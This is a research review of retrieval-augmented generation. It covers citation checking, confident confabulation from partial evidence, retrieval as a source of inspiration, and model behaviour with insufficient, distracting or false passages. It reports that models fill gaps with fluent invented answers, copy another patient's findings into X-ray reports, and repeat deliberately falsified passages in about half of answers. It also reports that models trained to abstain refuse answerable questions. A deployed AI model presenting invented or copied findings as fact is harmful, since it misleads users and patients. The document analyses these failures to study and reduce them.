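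The result depends on what the links led to. The researchers took them from the search engine Perplexity, and the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find the right answer. This resembles a model misreading a good source rather than copying a mistake from a bad one, in which case a reader who opened the link would find the same mistake.

The same data show how much more checking could achieve. Participants opened at least one link for 25% of the wrong answers that had links. They rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers when they opened a link and 24.2% when they did not. Together these give

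0.25 × 37.0% + 0.75 × 24.2% ≈ 27%,

which is the overall share they caught when sources were present. If everyone had opened a link and done as well as those who did, the share would have risen only to 37%. In fact, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

Evidence for the critics comes from readers who know their subject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a retrieval system called CORA, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their wrong decisions fell from 215 to 128 out of 736, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

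In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage did.

Relying on apparent support was sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support in at least one citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But this misled the physicians when a passage seemed to fit a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

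The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The numbers are also small, and nobody saw CORA's answers without citations. The study therefore can't show that citations caused the physicians to defer to CORA. It does show that there can be fewer wrong decisions overall even when experts find some errors hard to resist.

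Citations can make readers miss only the errors that they would otherwise have caught. Theta's readers caught 21.8% of its wrong answers when they had neither sources nor explanations. Even if citations had reduced this to zero, retrieval would have left them better off as long as it cut errors by more than 21.8%. Experts have more to lose. If a physician's share of errors caught fell from 92% to 35%, errors would have to fall by nearly 90% to compensate. This is only an illustration, because both percentages come from answers with citations. Still, it suggests that the critics' case is strongest for expert readers, and that people who know little about a subject probably gain from retrieval even if they trust citations too much.

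None of these experiments measured both parts of the formula with retrieval on and off. A direct test would have one model answer the same questions both ways, show its actual answers to readers, and count the wrong answers they accept. It would also have to count the correct answers they reject, because a reader who distrusts every answer accepts no wrong ones but also learns nothing from the correct ones.

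### Partial evidence and confident wording

An error can also be harder to notice when the answer sounds surer than it should. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) argues that partial evidence makes models sound too sure on questions that need several steps. Suppose someone asks who led the council when it closed the weighbridge where Ada Moss worked. The model needs to know where she worked, when the council closed it and who led the council then. The passage about the weighbridge gives the workplace and the year, 1958, but not the leader's name. Lathkar proposes that a model with part of the chain confirmed will fill in the rest from parametric memory, in fluent and specific language.

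Lathkar tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 160 three-step questions, adding true intermediate facts to prompts that already contained retrieved passages. The score meant to measure confident error was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. With one added fact but no retrieved passages, it was 0.534, not significantly different from chance (0.5).

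To compute the score, a program first estimates how confident each answer sounds from its hedging phrases and the number of names in it. Each question also has a label recording whether another retrieval method, which searches a network of linked facts, produced a better answer than ordinary retrieval. If one question is drawn at random from those where the other method did better and one from the rest, the score is the chance that the first received the more confident answer. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not help predict which method would do better.

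This score is only a proxy for confident error. If both methods fail, the question counts as one where the other method did no better, even if the answer was confidently wrong. The labels also did not change as Lathkar added facts, so the score does not measure whether the new answers were right.

The increase from 0.613 to 0.656 is small, about the size of the standard error for a score based on 160 questions (roughly 0.04). The reported significance levels compare each score with 0.5 rather than with each other. The smaller Claude Haiku peaked with two added facts, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no rise with one. Lathkar attributes these differences to the models' capability, but they could also be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence for a plausible idea. Researchers could test the idea more directly by marking every answer right or wrong and comparing the confidence of the wrong ones.

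### When a citation works as a check

Defenders of retrieval can reply that a citation at least lets readers check the claim. This holds even when the model cites a source it didn't use to produce the claim, because readers only need to know whether the source supports it.

The reply holds only if readers open the source, find the relevant passage, check whether it establishes the claim, and are willing to give up the answer if it does not. They also have to search separately for claims without a citation, and may need a second source for important claims in case the first is wrong. At the pace of the postgraduates who checked citations for Fan and colleagues, checking a report with 100 claims would take more than eight hours.

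Software can speed up checking by showing the passage itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Participants given a few passages retrieved from the source document judged the answers about as well as those given the whole document, and faster. Those given a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer also worked quickly, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

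Users still need judgment when they are given passages. The physicians who used CORA could see the cited text, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that developers test displays that show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require an explicit check before the user changes a decision.

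## The case for retrieving material to provoke new ideas

The objections to citations concern answers that readers take as fact. A researcher looking for a hypothesis, or a writer looking for a plot, instead wants retrieved text to prompt ideas it doesn't already contain. The case for this use rests on an old view of creativity, in which new ideas are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things.

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation* (1964) for this view and illustrates it with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The problem was how to train a model with many layers, each of which passes its output to the next. The inspiration was the chain rule, which calculus uses to find rates of change in linked quantities. Suppose that when one weight rises slightly, the first layer's output rises twice as much, the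 second layer's output rises half as much as the first's, and the final error rises three times as much as the second's. The chain rule multiplies these rates, 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so the error rises three times as fast as the weight, and training should lower the weight. The chain rule was centuries old, but combining it with the problem of training a layered model gave a way to adjust every weight.

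Retrieving a passage can help a language model produce new ideas even when the passage contains nothing new to the model, because it can bring up knowledge the model would not have connected with the problem. Models learn to favour frequent patterns, as Liu and colleagues point out, while a new hypothesis joins concepts that rarely appear together and therefore starts with a low probability. A model has met the chain rule many times in training, for example, but a retrieved passage about it could still help by making continuations that use the rule more likely.

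### Why a close match can be a poor inspiration

A similarity search for ways to train a many-layered model would mostly return papers about training such models, which a researcher in the field has probably already read. A textbook page on the chain rule would rank far lower because it shares little vocabulary with the question.

*TCA-SIR* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2026) gives the example of a bridge modelled on bone. Bone is light but resists fracture because a hard shell surrounds a web-like interior, and an engineer can build the same structure in other materials. A description of bone tissue shares little with a description of a bridge except this principle. Bone also heals itself and stores calcium, so the engineer must pick out the one property that matters for the bridge.

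Choosing papers by distance alone doesn't work either, since most papers on distant subjects are useless for any given problem. A good source of inspiration can be about a distant subject, but it must fit the structure of the problem, and the usual similarity score doesn't measure that fit.

*ResearchBench* tests whether models can recognise such papers. Its software took 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later, and extracted each paper's research question and the earlier papers, usually two or three, that had inspired its hypothesis. Doctoral students checked 62 of the extractions and found major errors in five. *ResearchBench* then gave the models the titles and abstracts of 75 papers, mixing the true inspirations with decoys from the same topic, the same discipline and other disciplines.

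Picking three papers at random would find 4% of the true inspirations. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models tested, found 45.7% when it could keep three papers and 83.4% when it could keep fifteen. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but even they could often recognise a useful paper among those they were given.

The models also tended to choose papers similar to the original. GPT-4o's list of fifteen included 55% of the decoys closest to the original paper, 10% of those from the same discipline and 2% of those from other disciplines. Some of the closest decoys may have been reasonable choices. But Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures and attributed 56 to models judging relevance by overlapping words in the title or abstract, and 23 to models missing helpful papers from disciplines that use different terms.

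### From an inspiration to a hypothesis

Before language models, automated work of this kind mostly followed Don Swanson's "ABC" scheme. If some papers connect A with B, and others connect B with C, then A and C may be connected even though nobody has written about both. The scheme can produce the hypothesis that a drug affects a disease, but it can't describe a new method or take account of a researcher's constraints.

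In *SciMON*, Wang and colleagues instead gave a model a description of a problem and asked it to write an idea in ordinary sentences. Their system drew inspirations from three kinds of source. The examples below come from a problem about language models that have to keep acquiring knowledge.

| Source | What the system retrieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar problems | The key term from an earlier solution | Linked knowledge graph |
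| A network of concepts from past papers | Concepts directly connected to the topic | Image matching |
| The original paper's reference list | Titles closest to the paper | Episodic memory in lifelong language learning |

The reference list gives the system a considerable hint, because the researchers who solved the problem had chosen those papers themselves.

*SciMON* also uses retrieval to push ideas away from existing work. After the model writes an idea, the system retrieves the 20 most similar ideas in its collection. If any has a similarity above 0.6, the system shows them to the model and asks for something significantly different, repeating this until none is above 0.6. A model could pass this check by rewording an idea without changing it, so it is only a rough test of novelty. Human experts judged the resulting ideas to be far behind published papers in novelty, depth and usefulness,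 though the models used were GPT-4 and its predecessors.

The MOOSE systems, which began in 2024, split the work into choosing an inspiration and composing a hypothesis from it. An and Yang (2026), in *MOOSE-Copilot*, set out the method. Call the research background b, the collection of papers I, the inspiration chosen at step j iⱼ, and the hypothesis after that step hⱼ. The starting hypothesis, h₀, is empty. The probability of reaching a final hypothesis h is then approximately

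P(h | b) ≈ P(i₁ | b, h₀, I) × P(h₁ | b, h₀, i₁) × P(i₂ | b, h₁, I) × P(h₂ | b, h₁, i₂) × …

For backpropagation, b is the problem of training a layered model. The system first searches I and picks i₁, a text on the chain rule. It then combines i₁ with b to write h₁, a proposal to find each weight's effect on the error by multiplying rates of change through the layers. A second search, using h₁, might find a text on storing intermediate results, which would suggest starting at the last layer and reusing each product.

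If the system picks the chain rule 10% of the time, and turns it into the right proposal half of those times, the first step succeeds 5% of the time. Even if it always turned the chain rule into the right proposal, the rate would be only 10%. The system therefore tries several inspirations at each step. With three per step, it would have 27 hypotheses after three steps, so it ranks them as it goes and keeps only the best.

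The formula assumes that most hypotheses come from a background plus inspirations found in the literature. The MOOSE researchers based this assumption on discussions with scientists and on psychological research, but not every discovery fits the formula easily. For example, retrieval would contribute little to a hypothesis that began with an odd instrument reading.

Supplying the right papers also doesn't guarantee the right hypothesis. In another *ResearchBench* test, models received the papers that had inspired a published hypothesis and had to compose the hypothesis themselves. The best model earned 57.5% of the available marks for covering its key points. Of 100 failures, 52 left out important information and 27 combined the ideas only superficially.

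The ranking can go wrong too. An and Yang tested how well their system could recover the hypotheses published in 51 papers. It recovered 12.7% of the hypotheses' elements when it chose which rough hypothesis to refine, and 18.3% when a model that could see the published answer made the choice, so the system had generated better candidates than the ones it chose. Both figures understate the system's usefulness if it proposed good hypotheses that differed from the published ones.

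### Searching by principle

TCA-SIR (target-conditioned abstraction and scientific inspiration retrieval) tries to match papers to problems by the principle that could carry over, such as the shell and web of bone. For each problem and candidate paper, a model writes down what the paper offers that problem, then scores how well it would transfer. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani used *ResearchBench* examples to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama for this task, then tested it on 240 other problems from the benchmark.

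| Method, all with the same base model | True inspirations among the top three of 75 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, writes a principle for each problem first | 21.9% |
| Untrained, picks papers directly | 37.1% |
| Trained to score papers only | 44.3% |
| Trained to write a principle and score papers | 48.1% |

Asking the untrained model to write out a principle made it much worse, often because the principle was too vague to be useful. With training, the full method beat direct picking by 11 points, but the version that only learned to score papers beat it by about seven. The four-point difference is slightly less than the margin of error on either figure, so the evidence that written principles improve the search is weak.

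The two main published examples also each stay within one field. In one, a paper about lithium–sulfur batteries inspires another lithium–sulfur battery, and in the other, a helium tank for one X-ray satellite inspires the tank for the next. TCA-SIR found more specific lessons than the untrained model. For the battery, it named the chemical groups that hold unwanted compounds in place, while the untrained model recommended functionalized carbon in general. But an ordinary similarity search would probably have found both papers.

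The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write a new analysis for every pair. In a collection of 191,000 papers, one question would need 191,000 analyses. A practical system would first have to narrow the collection with a search that takes less computation, which might discard the remote papers that the method is meant to find.

For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 lead authors of 207 recent computer science papers which earlier work had advanced their projects or could have done so. These lead authors also approved 894 research questions, worded as they stood before the main findings. A retrieval system receives a question and has to find the papers that the lead authors named.

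The best similarity search put 48% of the credited papers in its top 20. Search agents write their own queries and read the results before searching again. With older models that could not have seen the finished projects in training, they reached at most 42%. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen them, reached 51%. When a model first wrote an abstract for an imagined useful paper, and the search then looked for papers similar to it, the success rate on the projects' central questions fell from 40% to 23%. This may be because the imagined abstract biases the search towards a solution the model could already produce.

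The credited papers were no more similar to the questions than papers the authors considered and rejected. The study's design partly explains this, since every rejected paper either appeared in the project's reference list or ranked highly in a search. The comparison therefore shows that similarity can't separate inspiring papers from other related ones, but not that inspiring papers are usually dissimilar to the questions.

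The design may also make the search results look better than they are. Authors could credit a paper they had not cited only if one of two search programs had first suggested it. One of the two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored highest on questions about particular subfields, where 44% of the credited papers were uncited. Missing a remote paper that neither the authors nor these two programs had found could not lower a program's score.

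A perfect score may not be possible, however, because the authors judged with hindsight and people disagree about what inspired a project. When coauthors of one paper labelled it separately, they identified only 43% to 60% of the first author's choices. Still, nearly half of the credited papers came from outside the project's own subject area, so researchers do seem to value ideas from elsewhere, even within a collection that is mostly computer science.

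### Twenty uses for a fork

In a 2026 conference paper, *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues examined how text supplied in a prompt affects a model's ideas. They used a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for a household object.

The test objects were bamboo, chopsticks, a fork, a shoe, soap and a teapot. Four open-weight models, with 24 to 32 billion weights, proposed 20 uses for each object under each of six conditions, for a total of 2,880 answers. In four conditions, the prompt included a different snippet of up to about 50 words for each answer. Depending on the condition, the snippets described the object itself, the things most similar to it in a dictionary database, the things least similar to it, or things drawn at random. The other two conditions had no snippet. One was a plain request,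 and the other asked for several candidate answers with their probabilities.

The same four models then rated every answer from 1 to 100. A program sorted each set of 20 answers into categories by the words they contained.

| Condition | Judged novelty | Judged value | Categories per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 69.0 | 71.9 | 9.4 |
| Several candidates with probabilities | 71.6 | 79.0 | 9.0 |
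| Snippet about the object | 80.8 | 82.3 | 9.8 |
| Snippet about a similar thing | 81.6 | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| Snippet about an unrelated thing | 81.1 | 70.5 | 12.4 |
| Snippet about a random thing | 85.4 | 79.9 | 8.7 |

All four kinds of snippet raised judged novelty by more than ten points. Random snippets raised it most, snippets about the object raised value most, and unrelated snippets produced the most categories. Wong and colleagues conclude that the type of context changes the direction of the output and doesn't improve creativity uniformly.

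Their examples for the fork show what some of these scores reward.

| Snippet | A fact it contains | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Loosen the soil in a small plant pot |
| Forks | Early two-tined forks were for carving | Carve meat, as early two-tined forks did |
| Pitchforks | Old pitchforks doubled as improvised weapons | Use a pitchfork as an improvised weapon |
| Friesian horses | They have abundant hair on their legs | Tease tangles out of a Friesian's leg hair |
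| The virginal, an early keyboard instrument | Its strings are plucked | Pluck the strings of a virginal |

The answers about carving and weapons each repeat a supplied fact as if it were an idea, and the one about weapons isn't about a table fork. The horse and the virginal prompted new uses for the fork, though not very good ones. The model's answers included the caveats that a comb would be more comfortable for the horse and that the fork would not give the virginal its proper sound.

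The judges saw only the answers, so they could not tell when an answer repeated its snippet. This could inflate the novelty scores, and perhaps also the value scores for snippets about the object, since a use people have actually made of a fork is likely to seem practical. Comparing each answer with its snippet would show how often answers repeated their snippets.

The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the gain. Every prompt with a snippet asked for a "new" answer, but the plain request asked only for an answer. A fairer comparison would use the same word in both. The models that wrote the answers also judged them, and they may share tastes that people don't. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding human judges.

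Unrelated snippets led to 12.4 categories and random ones to 8.7. This difference is puzzling because nearly everything in a dictionary has little to do with forks, so a random snippet should usually be unrelated too. All four models received the same snippets, only 20 per object in each condition, so the particular snippets may have mattered more than their distance from the object.

GPT-5 wrote all the snippets, so the experiment tests the effect of supplying text but not of searching for it. A snippet may not need to be accurate to provoke ideas, because a false statement about virginals could still suggest plucking something with a fork. Accuracy does matter once the model repeats the snippet as history, as it did with the two-tined fork.

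### Stories, jokes and poems

Retrieval for fiction dates from about the same time as *SciMON*. *GROVE* (Wen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) built a collection from 1,500 film plot summaries. Given a plot, mood, genre and subject, the system retrieved the summary that best matched all four and showed it to ChatGPT as an example. ChatGPT wrote a story, listed what the story left unexplained, invented explanations and worked the best of them into a new version.

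Three evaluators with degrees in English literature gave stories from a prompt with a retrieved example 3.40 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 3.21 for stories from a simpler prompt. But retrieval doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. When Wen and colleagues removed the retrieved example and kept everything else, ChatGPT's creativity rating went from 3.50 to 3.49. Relevance to the request fell more, from 4.22 to 4.00.

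They also tested whether the stories copied the retrieved ones. The overlap was 7% for single words, 1% for two-word sequences and zero for sequences of three or four words, and a commercial plagiarism checker found nothing. These results rule out copied sentences but not a plot or twist retold in new words, which is the more likely kind of borrowing when a model uses a story as an example.

Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tried to borrow only the structure of existing jokes. Their system writes jokes about news headlines for an international competition and sometimes has to include two given words. It searches 98 jokes labelled with the mechanism that makes each one work, such as irony or taking a phrase literally. It gives the model four of them and tells it to use their mechanisms and angles but not their wording or characters.

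The researchers read the results themselves and thought retrieval had improved the jokes more than any other change, especially when the two required words had no obvious connection. Human voters in the competition showed no clear preference between the system and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a single prompt, in English, Spanish or Chinese. The largest gap was in Spanish, where the system led by 42 rating points, equivalent to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. Gemini was slightly ahead in the other two languages. Only 25 of the 300 test items in each language required a particular pair of words, so the competition gave little weight to the cases where retrieval seemed to help most.

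In *Poetry in RAGs* (2025), Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina asked two OpenAI models for poems in the style of interwar Greek poets. Their system searched more than 600 poems by theme and showed the model examples by the chosen poet. Expert readers rated the generated poems without seeing the prompts.

| Average score out of 7 | With retrieval | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Theme | 4.19 | 4.13 |
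| Creativity | 3.01 | 3.07 |
| Versification | 1.69 | 1.76 |

Each model had only two or three readers, and they agreed only moderately, so none of these differences means much alone. The scores for verse were poor either way. A search by theme ignores rhyme and metre, so it may miss the poems that best demonstrate them. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina suggest a search that takes rhyme into account.

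In both the stories and the poems, retrieval improved fidelity to the request slightly more than creativity, as one would expect from systems that look for the closest match. Neither study tried a deliberately distant example, such as a comic plot for a tragedy, so they provide little evidence on whether unfamiliar combinations would help fiction.

### Texts that mix fact and invention

Some kinds of writing need both jobs done at once. Satire about the news has to get the news right and then depart from it, and historical fiction has to place invented people in a real past. Here is a satirical sentence based on the invented weighbridge passage:

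> The council sold the Corrie Street scale, which had given accurate weights for 47 years, to a scrap dealer who paid by the pound and brought his own scale.

The passage supports the sale and the 47 years, from 1911 to 1958. It doesn't mention honest weights, the terms of the sale or a second scale. Readers can infer from the genre that something is invented, but not which details. Most would recognise the second scale as the joke. But a dealer might well have paid by the pound, and a reader who knows that the sale took place could easily take that detail as fact too.

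*Using large language models to 'lighten the mood'* reports two online experiments, with 89 and 151 people, in which models rewrote news summaries as satire. Participants found the summaries engaging and informative, and people who seldom follow the news liked them most. These readers may also be the least able to spot an invented detail, because they have less knowledge to check it against, so they could find a summary informative even if what they learned from it was false.

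Historical fiction has the same difficulty, but the signs are less obvious. *GROVE* fills gaps in a story by asking the model for "factual" background, which the model makes up. This is harmless when the missing fact is the cause of a future catastrophe. But a third of the system's 1,800 test cases were for historical fiction, where the same instruction can lead the model to invent history that sounds researched.

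Automated checks may work better on the factual side of such writing than on the creative side. *Grounded Satirical Generation with RAG*, a 2026 paper by Ona De Gibert on Finnish satire, used language models as judges. According to PulseAugur's *New RAG method generates satirical content with political focus*, the models' ratings correlated strongly with human ratings of political relevance but poorly with human ratings of humour. Relevance is different from accuracy, though, because a joke can be relevant to a real event and still misreport it.

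A system could mark the details that its retrieved text supports, using the same test as for a factual answer. The unmarked details would still include both inventions and true facts from parametric memory, like the coronation in 1911. An author's note could separate the two, but only if the note passed the test for facts.

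## What models do when the retrieved text is incomplete, irrelevant or wrong

Supporters and critics of retrieval disagree about how much retrieved text displaces a model's memory. Lewis and colleagues found evidence for both sides in the earliest system. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the retrieved passages prompted the book titles, but the model completed them from memory.

In another test in the same paper, the retrieved passages largely decided the system's answers, and its memory counted for little. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" When the system retrieved from the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named the 2016 leader 70% of the time. With the 2018 copy, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time. It named the leader from the other year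 only 4% to 12% of the time.

### When the decisive fact is missing

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if it yields at least one plausible answer. The answer need not be true, so a checker can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. But the text has to make every necessary connection. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes enough if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. By this definition, the weighbridge passage is sufficient for the question of when the weighbridge opened, but not for when Ada Moss retired.

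Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by this definition, then sorted five models' answers into correct, abstained and wrong.

| Model | Sufficient text: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient text: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
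| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient text, so the differences between models are uncertain. Still, every model abstained on at least half of those questions and answered at least 15% of them wrongly.

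On three larger sets of questions, the better models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. In other cases, the model combined information from the text with information from memory. For example, one text listed the actresses in a film, but the question also required knowing which role one of them had played in a television series. A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

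Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. They suggest that any retrieved text makes a model more confident. But some of the fall is intended, because retrieval lets a model answer questions that it otherwise couldn't.

Separating the two effects requires questions that neither the model nor the collection can answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains 300 such questions about the video game Minecraft and 700 answerable ones. The retrieval system could search the game's wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025, and the unanswerable questions concerned features documented later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, so a model should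 reply that it doesn't know. Gemma 4 31B did, but Qwen3 32B replied that the item does not exist and therefore provides no points. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8, when the correct answer is 4.

Across 27 models, some of which ran both with and without extended reasoning, retrieval raised the average share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained from 17.1% to 56.4%. This is compatible with the earlier finding because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, while Thakur and colleagues counted only those on questions that nothing available could answer. On this evidence, retrieval usually makes models more likely to abstain when they lack an answer, although they still fail to do so in more than 40% of cases. Those failures include replies like Qwen's, which deny that the item exists. Such denials are partly excusable, because the prompt didn't warn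 the models that the game might have changed.

Further searching undid part of the improvement. When the models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the share fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and based an answer on it. The experiment can't show whether the extra text or the repeated prompting caused the decline, but the result raises a concern about systems that search several times per question, as most current ones do.

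The difficulty seems to be that a passage on a closely related subject can look like an answer. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) describes a much easier case, in which a system has to say whether it has ever discussed some topic with the user. On topics that had never come up, a system that retrieved from past conversations abstained 99% of the time, while a model with the same history trained into its weights abstained 8.7%. The retrieval system was instructed to say no if the passages were irrelevant, and the passages had low similarity scores. A search for copper horse armour, by contrast, returns pages about horse armour, which look relevant even if they don't contain the answer.

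A model's confidence in each token might help detect answers that it completes from memory. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested this with four small models. They used each model's token probabilities to measure how unlikely an answer was, given the question and the passages. The method's score is the chance that an unsupported answer was less likely by this measure than a supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored between 0.81 and 0.91 when they planted unsupported details in otherwise sound answers.

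With only the top-ranked passage, the method's signal was sometimes reversed. It scored 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on one set of questions and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on another. In some of these cases, the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model filled in a plausible answer from memory, to which it assigned a high probability. With a second passage, both scores rose to about 0.75. The 0.200 score is imprecise because only seven of the 100 answers were supported. Still, Lathkar's idea of anchored confabulation, in which partial evidence leads to a fluent and confident answer, would predict this failure.

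Training a model to abstain more tends to make it abstain on answerable questions too. Thakur and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with Trust-Align 3B, a version trained to abstain more. The training raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models trained to abstain showed a similar tradeoff, and none of the three did much better than an ordinary model with the same level of caution.

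Training a model to abstain can also fail. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the text was insufficient. On multi-step questions, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on ordinary answers alone had eliminated abstention, and the 400 "I don't know" examples restored only a little of it.

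A more flexible method is to leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards whether to show its answer. Joren and colleagues combined a check of whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. On one dataset, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, its answers were more than five percentage points more accurate than with a threshold based on confidence alone. The other 30% of questions would go unanswered, including some that the model had answered correctly.

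### When the passages are about something else

Text on a related subject does more harm than text that is obviously irrelevant. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* reports that the instruction-tuned model declined almost every easy question when given a random document, and answered only 0.7% wrongly. When given a distracting document on a related subject, it answered 29.7% wrongly, declined 61.8% and answered only 8.5% correctly, even though it could answer most of these questions without any document.

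*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the harm also grows as distracting passages accumulate. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that when no passage held the answer, removing the most distracting ones halved the number of wrong answers, because models declined to answer more often.

The same problem affects assistants that store notes about their users. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with asthma who asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The store contains a warning that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, and a note that a friend took it and felt better. A search by similarity may rank the friend's experience above the warning. Ha, Kim and colleagues also examined wrong answers to questions that the stored conversations could not settle. In about two thirds of these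 cases, loosely related notes of different kinds had made the question look answerable.

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval where the retrieved text always describes a different patient. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images, wrote reports on 100 chest X-rays. It was given the X-ray alone, the X-ray plus reports on the three most similar images from other patients, or the X-ray plus three reports that shared no disease with it. A program then extracted the medical findings from each report and compared them with those in the patient's original report.

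| What the model saw | Clinical F1 | Hallucination rate | Rate traceable to retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| X-ray and similar reports | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| X-ray and mismatched reports | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The hallucination rate is the share of generated reports with at least one finding that the original report lacks. Clinical F1 rewards correct findings and penalizes both false and missed ones:

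F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed).

Both can rise because a model that mentions more findings will get more right and more wrong. Suppose four patients have eight findings between them. Without retrieval, the model reports one correctly, misses seven and invents one. Its F1 is 2 / (2 + 1 + 7), or 0.2, and one report in four contains an invention. With retrieval, it reports three correctly, misses five and invents four, spread over three reports. Its F1 doubles to 6 / (6 + 4 + 5), or 0.4, so a developer who looked only at F1 would conclude that retrieval had helped. But three reports in four now contain an invention.

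Three full reports mention many findings, so a model might invent one of them by chance. To check this, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports the model had written from the X-ray alone with the similar and mismatched reports, which it had not seen. In 18% of cases, a false finding also appeared in those reports. Chance overlap therefore explains only a small part of the 76% and 98% they observed when the model did see them.

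The wording confirms that the model copied. When it was given similar reports, 95% of its outputs contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own report. None of the outputs written from the X-ray alone did. The copied text included "right breast is absent" and the position of another patient's catheter.

Better ranking by image similarity would probably not prevent these false findings. For 24 of the 28 X-rays that showed no disease, the search found at least one abnormal report, because the similarity score mostly reflects anatomy and how the technician took the image. Retrieval caused false findings about as often in the most similar quarter of cases (84%) as in the least similar quarter (80%). Keeping only reports that partly agreed with the patient's true diagnosis removed 61% of the false findings from the retrieved text without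 losing any useful ones. But the true diagnosis isn't available in practice, so a separate program would have to estimate it from the image.

The model was weak at reading X-rays and missed most real findings in every condition, so it could get little from the images to check the text against. A specialist model might copy much less. The 100 images also came from only 27 patients. Still, the experiment is strong evidence about this model, and it shows how a model can take findings from reports intended as background and attribute them to the wrong person.

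### When the passage is wrong

A false passage can be sufficient by the definition of Joren and colleagues. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) edited sets of passages so that they consistently gave a false answer, which can also show whether a model used a passage. One question asked how Caitlin Clark's arrival in the American women's basketball league had affected attendance. The original passage reported a 48% rise. When they changed the figure to 35%, GPT-5.4 answered 35%, and also copied the total attendance correctly. The answer is false, but the passage supports it and the model evidently took the figure from there.

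Selvam and Ghosh collected 897 answers to questions like this from GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models repeated the false claim in about 49% of the answers, declined to answer in 16%, and gave the original fact in only 2.5%. In most of the others, they avoided the point or gave both versions.

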